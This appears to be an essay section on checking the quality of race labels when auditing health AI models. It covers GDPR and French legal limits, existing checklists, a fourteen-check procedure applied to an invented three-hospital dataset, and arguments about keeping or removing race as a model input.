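In some countries, developers may lack the race labels they need to audit a model by race. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. France is stricter. Its Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may use facts such as a person's birthplace, but may not be based on ethnic or racial origin.

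Supporters of limits on collecting racial data argue that nobody can misuse a list that doesn't exist. This is a serious argument in Europe, where governments once used population registers to find Jews. But the limits also make discrimination harder to measure. A French hospital can compare a model's results for patients born in Algeria and patients born in France, but the French-born children of Algerian parents would be counted with everyone else born in France.

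The restriction still applies when developers estimate race from surnames. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information counts as sensitive if someone can infer a sensitive characteristic from it. The case concerned sexual orientation, which a reader could infer from the name of an official's partner, but the reasoning would also cover a race label that software derives from a name.

The AI Act now has a limited exception for audits. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, developers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they protect people's rights and meet several conditions. One condition is that they could not detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, such as synthetic data. This is often easy to argue for a subgroup audit, since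 synthetic data can't show how a model performs on real patients.

The 2024 version of this exception also required developers to delete the sensitive data once they had corrected the bias. Deletion protects patients, but it makes an audit hard to repeat when race labels arrive late or someone finds an error in the old ones. A developer subject to such a condition should keep the group totals, the code and a description of the labels so that others can at least check the calculation.

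An exception for using race data also doesn't help if nobody collected the data. If a hospital never asked about race, the developer has to recruit volunteers who report their own race, or test the model in another country, where the categories may mean something different. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position that would loosen the rules more broadly and open more personal data to AI training. The position is not yet law, and even if it passes, French hospital records will still have no race field to audit.

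## The checklist applied to one dataset

Developers can already choose from several checklists for health AI. Most of them cover race, but few of the questions are about whether the race labels are correct.

### What existing checklists cover

The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) comes from an American group of health systems and technology companies. It has 178 questions for developers to answer before they pilot a model. Several are useful for race data, such as whether outsiders can audit the data's lineage, whether race or a stand-in for it affects decisions, and whether Black patients are more likely to have missing or poor data.

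None of the 178 questions is specifically about who recorded each patient's race. One covers how and when staff measured every predictor in the model, but a developer who uses race only for an audit can leave race out of the answer because it isn't a predictor. In the coalition's sample answers, a team reports that Black patients had more emergency admissions than other patients at the same risk score. The reviewer asks which risk threshold the team chose, but not how the hospital knew which patients were Black.

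AcademyHealth's *Companion Guide* (2023), from an association of health services researchers, is more specific about race. It distinguishes race as patients describe it from race as staff perceive it, and tells researchers to report a limitation if they don't know the source of the race labels. It also compares four responses to missing labels: deleting the records, estimating the labels, extracting them from notes with software, and linking to other records. But it has no procedure for measuring how often the labels are wrong.

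Runquist's November 2026 article includes a checklist for hospital leaders to use before buying an AI tool, along with criteria for keeping race as a model variable. A hospital is well placed to demand answers at that point, but it is late to fix problems because the developer has already trained the model and may no longer have the original race codes. Runquist also acknowledges that the evidence mostly concerns bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

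| Question about race data | Coalition for Health AI | AcademyHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Who recorded it? | Only a general question about how developers acquired their data | Yes, with advice on each source |
| How much is missing? | Yes, with a comparison between groups | Yes, but no agreed limit |
| How accurate are the labels? | General questions about data quality | A general question, with no calculation |
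| Is each group large enough? | Developers document any limits | Researchers choose a threshold |
| What changed along the way? | Yes, in detail | A general question about provenance |

Neither organisation sets a pass mark for race labels. The Coalition for Health AI wants developers to have thresholds for data quality but doesn't suggest any, and it describes its checklist as a way to weigh risks and benefits rather than a pass-or-fail test. That is reasonable for a checklist that covers every kind of health AI, but a developer working with one dataset has to decide which problems are bad enough to act on.

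### Fourteen checks, in order

The checks below start with paperwork because a missing permission can make the other checks pointless. Tracing the labels comes before counting them, since a conversion error can change every count.

| Check | Evidence to request | Calculation or test | What counts as failure | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What will race be used for? | Written plan | List each use and each group the developer will make claims about | No list | Judgement |
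| 2. Does the permission cover each use? | Registration forms, data agreements, tribal approvals | Compare each use with the wording | Any use outside the wording | Law and judgement |
| 3. Do the categories match across sites? | Every form and code list, with dates | Compare the lists side by side | One name covers different people at different sites | Evidence that categories differ |
| 4. Who supplied the labels? | Source codes, interviews with registration staff | Share known to be self-reported, by site | Under 90% at any site | Evidence that source matters; judgement for 90% |
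| 5. Can each label be traced to the original entry? | Original column, mapping scripts | Count each category before and after every step | An unmapped code, or over 5% "Other" at any site | Judgement |
| 6. Is race missing unevenly? | Blanks, with reasons | Missing share by site, year and outcome | Over 10% at any site, or a 5-point difference by outcome | Evidence that blanks are uneven; judgement for both numbers |
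| 7. Do two records of one patient agree? | Repeat visits or linked records | Positive agreement for each group | Under 80% | Judgement |
| 8. Are the labels correct? | Survey of patients | PPV of the group's label, plus PPV of the comparison label, minus 1 | Under 0.8 | Arithmetic; judgement for 0.8 |
| 9. Is each group represented? | Racial mix of the patients who will get the model | Representation ratio | Under 0.8 | Judgement |
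| 10. Does each group have enough events? | Events in each group | Margin of error for the model's sensitivity | Over 5 points | Arithmetic; judgement for 5 points |
| 11. Is the outcome recorded equally well? | A second source, or expert review | Share of true outcomes on record, by group | Groups differ by over 5 points | Evidence that this misleads audits; judgement for 5 points |
| 12. Are the model's inputs equally complete? | Blanks in each important input | Missing share by group | Groups differ by over 10 points | Judgement |
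| 13. Is the audit result stable? | A trial version of the model | Repeat the audit by site, with self-reports only and with estimates | The gap changes direction | Judgement |
| 14. Can a buyer see all of this? | Draft data statement | Compare it with checks 1 to 13 | Any result missing | Judgement |

The number in check 8 is the share of a real gap between two groups that would still show in an audit, if label errors are unrelated to the model's performance. A result under 0.8 means wrong labels would hide more than a fifth of the gap. The arithmetic is sound, but no study shows that 0.8 is the right cutoff.

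The limit for missing data is just as debatable. AcademyHealth found no clear standard, and cites a study that tested ways of filling in blanks when up to 20% of a field was missing. That is the range the researchers tested, and it shouldn't be read as a safe limit. AcademyHealth also describes an experiment by Johnson and colleagues, who deliberately damaged hospital records and calculated how many patients had a catheter removed promptly after surgery. For each 1% drop in the quality of birth dates and admission types, the share of patients wrongly left out of the calculation rose by 1%, so error rates well below 10% can matter.

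A developer can choose different thresholds but should write them down before seeing the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to pick thresholds the dataset already meets.

### An invented dataset from three hospitals

This example is invented. A developer has the records of 100,000 patients and wants to train a model to predict death within a year. The developer plans to audit the model for White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, and American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and may use race as an input.

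| | North | Central | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40,000 | 35,000 | 25,000 |
| How race enters the record | Patients fill in a tablet form | Desk staff type it in | Patients fill in a form, then software converts the codes |
| No race label | 1,600 (4%) | 7,700 (22%) | 0 |
| "Other" | 400 (1%) | 650 (2%) | 3,750 (15%) |
| American Indian or Alaska Native patients | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| Deaths among them | 16 | 10 | 6 |

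The file has 800 American Indian or Alaska Native patients in total, 32 of whom died. Here are the results of all 14 checks:

| Check | Result | Verdict | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use | An audit of five groups, and possibly a model input | Pass | Continue |
| 2. Permission | The forms tell patients that race helps the hospital check its quality of care; nobody consulted local tribes | Pass for the audit, fail for the input | Seek permission before using race as an input, and consult the tribes now |
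| 3. Categories | Only North offers "Middle Eastern or North African"; the others list these patients as White | Fail for this category | Make no claims about Middle Eastern patients |
| 4. Source | All self-reported at North and South, about half at Central | Fail at Central | Mark Central's labels as mixed |
| 5. Tracing | 15% of South's patients are "Other" | Fail at South | Repair the conversion |
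| 6. Missing labels | At Central, 35% of patients who died have no label, compared with 21% of survivors | Fail at Central | Look for earlier answers, then ask patients again |
| 7. Agreement | Central's labels against a county register: 94% for Black patients, 50% for American Indian patients | Fail for American Indian patients | Survey this group first |
| 8. Accuracy | Black 0.95; American Indian 0.82 overall and 0.59 at Central | Fail at Central | Run the audit with and without Central |
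| 9. Representation | Black 1.05; American Indian 0.56 | Fail for American Indian patients | Seek partner hospitals |
| 10. Events | 32 American Indian deaths, margin ±14 points; 150 Asian deaths, ±6 | Fail for both | Publish the margins and make no claim from the 32 deaths |
| 11. Outcome | The hospitals recorded 95% of White patients' deaths and 80% of American Indian patients' deaths | Fail | Link all patients to the state death register before training |
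| 12. Inputs | A kidney blood test is on file for 90% of White and 71% of American Indian patients | Fail | Store "not tested" as a separate value |
| 13. Stability | The Black–White gap is 5 to 7 points in every version; the American Indian–White gap changes direction | Pass for the first, fail for the second | Report the first and call the second unresolved |
| 14. Disclosure | The statement lists every result, including the failures | Pass | Publish it with the model |

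#### South's missing codes

With no blank race labels, South looked like the best of the three hospitals. But its conversion software had put every code it didn't recognise into "Other", including the code for patients who declined to answer. South still had the original entries, so the developer could sort the 3,750 patients again:

| Original entry | Patients |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1,450 |
| Declined or blank | 1,000 |
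| Black, under an outdated code | 550 |
| Other | 400 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 200 |
| Asian, under a detailed code | 150 |

The repair restores race labels for 2,350 patients and doesn't require contacting anyone. It also shows that 4% of South's patients have no label, the same share as at North.

#### What 32 deaths can show

If the model catches 80% of deaths, the margin of error with 32 deaths is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 32), or 14 percentage points either way. The true figure could be from about 66% to 94%.

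Even that requires testing the model on all 32 deaths. If the developer holds back a fifth of the patients for testing, that group will include only about six of the deaths, and the margin will exceed 30 points. Cross-validation, one of the methods in the Coalition for Health AI's checklist, avoids this. The developer splits the patients into five parts, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. All 32 deaths are then used for testing, each with a model trained without that patient's data.

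Some common sample-size rules would not reveal the problem. AcademyHealth cites guidance that a dataset should contain at least five outcome events for each input. By that rule, the 4,000 recorded deaths among the 100,000 patients are enough for 800 inputs, but a model trained on the American Indian patients alone could have only six.

Repairing the data helps a little. Including the 200 American Indian patients in South's "Other" category adds 8 deaths, which raises the total to 40 and narrows the margin to 12 points. The state death register adds 10 deaths that happened outside the three hospitals, which brings the total to 50 and the margin to 11 points. To reach the 246 deaths that check 10 requires, the developer would need about five times as many American Indian patients.

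#### When two checks pull in opposite directions

In the survey for check 8, 92% of the patients whom North lists as American Indian identified that way, compared with 90% at South and 60% at Central. Excluding Central's patients would raise the overall share from 83% to 91%, but it would remove 13 of the 50 deaths and widen the margin of error from 11 points to 13.

Neither version is clearly better, so the developer runs both. At North, the model catches 17 of 20 deaths among American Indian patients (85%), compared with 80% for White patients. At Central it catches 8 of 13 (62%) and at South 12 of 17 (71%). The difference between hospitals could come from Central's wrong labels, from worse predictions at Central and South, or from chance. Analyzing the same 50 deaths more carefully is unlikely to show which.

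The result for Black patients is much firmer. The model catches 74% of about 600 deaths in this group, compared with 80% of deaths among White patients. The gap is 7 points when the developer uses only North's self-reports, and 5 points when the developer fills in missing race data at Central with estimates.

### What to do when a check fails

Only two of the 14 checks passed for every group, hospital and use. The dataset can still be useful, but each failure needs its own response.

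The developer should first check whether the patient's original answer still exists. If it does, as at South, the developer should restore it before doing anything else. If several sources hold different answers, the developer needs a rule for choosing between them. AcademyHealth describes such a rule, which Hernandez and colleagues wrote for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). They used patients' survey answers first, then VA records, then military records, then Medicare records. They chose this order because it was the most accurate for minority groups.

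If nobody ever recorded an answer, the hospital has to ask the patient. AcademyHealth also reports on a New York hospital that changed its software and trained its registration staff to explain why they ask about race. The completeness of its race and ethnicity data improved by 76%. Central could do the same, but it would take months and couldn't include patients who have died, whose labels are missing most often. Doctors' notes might fill some of those gaps. In a study of 16,665 patients by Sholle and colleagues, software that read the notes increased the number of patients documented as Black by 26% and as Hispanic by 20%.

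With so few deaths, the developer needs a narrower claim or data from more hospitals, because reworking the existing file cannot add recorded deaths. The developer can still release the model for other groups if the statement makes clear that the model's performance for American Indian patients is unknown.

A faulty outcome label is the most serious failure, because the model learns from it. If the state refused access to its death register, the developer would be training on a file that lists as survivors a fifth of the American Indian patients who died, and correct race labels would not fix that. In that case, the developer should either stop or predict something the hospitals record well, such as death during a hospital stay.

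### Should developers remove unreliable race data?

After this many failures, it is tempting to delete the race column. The argument for doing so goes like this:

1. Race labels in health records are often wrong or missing, especially for minority patients.
2. Wrong labels can harm patients.
3. Removing the labels prevents that harm.
4. Removing them costs nothing of similar value.
5. Developers should therefore remove unreliable race labels.

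The first premise is true in general but not for every group. In the invented dataset, the labels for Black patients are good enough for an audit, but Central's labels for American Indian patients are not. A rule that treats the whole column as unreliable would discard the usable labels along with the unusable ones.

The second premise combines two kinds of harm. A clerk's mistake in recording race can change a patient's predicted risk if the model uses race as an input. In an audit, such mistakes can hide a gap between racial groups and falsely reassure a hospital.

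The third premise is mostly false. Deleting the race column stops a wrong label from changing a prediction, but models can detect race from scans, vital signs and notes, and an address or preferred language can carry similar information. When this leads to unfair results, AcademyHealth calls it unintentional proxy discrimination. It recommends collecting race even if the model doesn't use it, so that developers can look for proxies. Deleting race also doesn't correct for the American Indian deaths that the hospitals never recorded.

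A model that can detect race doesn't necessarily use it, as defenders of removal can fairly reply. Checking whether it does means comparing its predictions across racial groups, which requires race labels.

The fourth premise fails because the subgroup audit can't be done once race labels are removed. Without them, nobody would know about the 6-point gap in the invented dataset, which means that the model misses about 36 more deaths among Black patients than it would if it worked as well for them as for White patients.

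A better argument for deleting the labels is that a misleading audit can be worse than none. A hospital that saw only North's result for American Indian patients might conclude that the model works especially well for them. That is a good reason to withhold the result for that group and to take unreliable labels out of the model, but not to delete them from the dataset, because the developer will need them once more hospitals join.

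### The case for taking race out of the model

The best case for removing race as an input comes from older medical formulas. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a November review by the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that more specialties and institutions are dropping race-based tools. The trend shows that many doctors now reject race adjustment, but on its own it doesn't show that patients are better off.

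Kidney care has the clearest evidence of benefit from removing race. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the old race-adjusted formula delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia agreed to drop race from four tools. *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*, from the nursing leaders' association AONL, reports that 721 patients have moved onto or up the kidney transplant list since the systems began using a race-free formula. Donor kidneys are scarce, so some other patients must have moved down, but that is fair if the old ranking used a biased estimate.

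A race-free score should also indicate the same risk for everyone. The American Journal of Managed Care describes a comparison of four kidney formulas. With the race-free version of the standard blood test formula, Black patients at a commonly used cutoff were 1.3 times as likely to progress to kidney failure as other patients with the same score. The gap was substantially smaller than with the race-adjusted version. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 2.1, so the study can't rule out either equal risk or double the risk.

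Better formulas may not be enough to change care. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024) used the records of more than half a million patients to study how the new kidney formula affected doctors' decisions. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* reports the study's conclusion that changing the formula probably isn't enough for health equity because many other inequities remain.

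Change has also been slow. A New York City Health Department evaluation covering 2021 to 2023 found that seven health systems had removed race adjustment from one of the three tools the programme had prioritised. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging hospitals to use race-free kidney estimates for medication decisions.

Lung tests show that removing race from a formula can have drawbacks as well as benefits. Spirometry measures how much air a person can breathe out and how fast, and doctors compare the result with an expected value. Many older formulas set a lower expected value for Black patients, so a low result could look normal. According to a 2024 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted in the trade magazine *For The Record*, a race-neutral formula might change whether 12.5 million people in the United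 States count as having impaired breathing, about 5% of those who can take the test. Diagnoses of one type of impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall among White people.

For some patients, a new diagnosis would bring treatment or disability payments. Others could lose access to a job, since removing race might affect job eligibility for 2.28 million people. Whether the change helps a patient therefore depends on how the test result is used.

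The direction of the old adjustment also matters. KFF's earlier brief, *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, describes a heart disease calculator that estimated a higher risk for Black patients than for other patients with the same risk factors. This raised concern that doctors might overprescribe cholesterol drugs to Black patients, whereas the kidney formula led to too little care.

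All these tools are formulas with a few inputs, so anyone can see how race affects the result. In a model with hundreds of inputs, removing race may change very little, because other fields can take its place. The evidence from kidneys and lungs is therefore a good reason to doubt race adjustments, but a poor basis for predicting what will happen when a developer removes race from a large model.

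### The case for keeping race as an input

Race can be a useful input when another field means different things in different groups. For example, Black patients' family histories are less complete.

*Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity*, a 2026 review of published advice, lists race-conscious algorithms as a strategy for countries where health differs by race. Were and colleagues warn that discarding race can sometimes cause more harm. They recommend including it only when it makes the model fairer and the developer understands what it represents in the data.

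The Digital Medicine Society, which helps hospitals stop using race-based tools, argues that removing race need not make tools less precise, because relevant, evidence-based factors can tailor care better than broad racial categories. That is convincing when the records contain those factors. But if a hospital hasn't collected good family histories, a developer can't use them yet, and race may be the best available warning that a blank family history is unreliable.

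Anyone who wants to keep race as an input should have to show that it improves predictions for the affected group when the model is tested on patients who reported their own race, that no better measure is available, and that the hospitals using the model collect race the same way as the hospitals that supplied the training data. The invented dataset can't meet the last condition because its race labels already mix patients' answers with clerks' guesses.

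### The case for keeping race only for audits

Using race only for audits keeps a clerk's mistake in recording it from changing a patient's care, but still lets a hospital check whether the model works worse for one group. Labeling errors are also easier to handle in an audit. A developer can estimate how much of a gap between groups they hide, or withhold a result that rests on poor labels, but neither step helps a patient whose predicted risk is wrong because of a label.

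The main weakness of using race only for audits is that an audit can reveal a gap without closing it. If the model misses more deaths among Black patients and race is not an input, the developer has to look for better inputs, more complete outcome labels or more data. Sometimes none of these will be enough, and including race as an input would have helped. The developer can measure how much it would have helped by training the model with and without race and comparing the results. Audit-only use is therefore the best default, and a developer who wants to include race as an input can use that comparison as evidence.

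### One dataset, different verdicts

The same 100,000 records are good enough for some purposes and not for others, even after the repairs:

| Use of the race labels | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describing who is in the dataset | Suitable, with blanks shown | 10.3% of patients have no label |
| Comparing Black and White patients | Suitable | Enough deaths, and a gap that survives every version of the audit |
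| Reporting results for Asian patients | Suitable with caution | The margin of error is about 6 points |
| Reporting results for American Indian patients | Unsuitable | 50 deaths, with results that conflict between hospitals |
| Giving American Indian patients more weight in training | Unsuitable | 17% of those labels are wrong, and weighting would multiply the errors |
| Using race as a model input | Unsuitable | No permission, and mixed sources |
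| Any claim about Middle Eastern patients | Unsuitable | Two hospitals recorded them as White |

Central's guesses are a bad basis for an audit, but they could be useful in a study of how staff perceive patients if Central can tell the researchers which labels are guesses.
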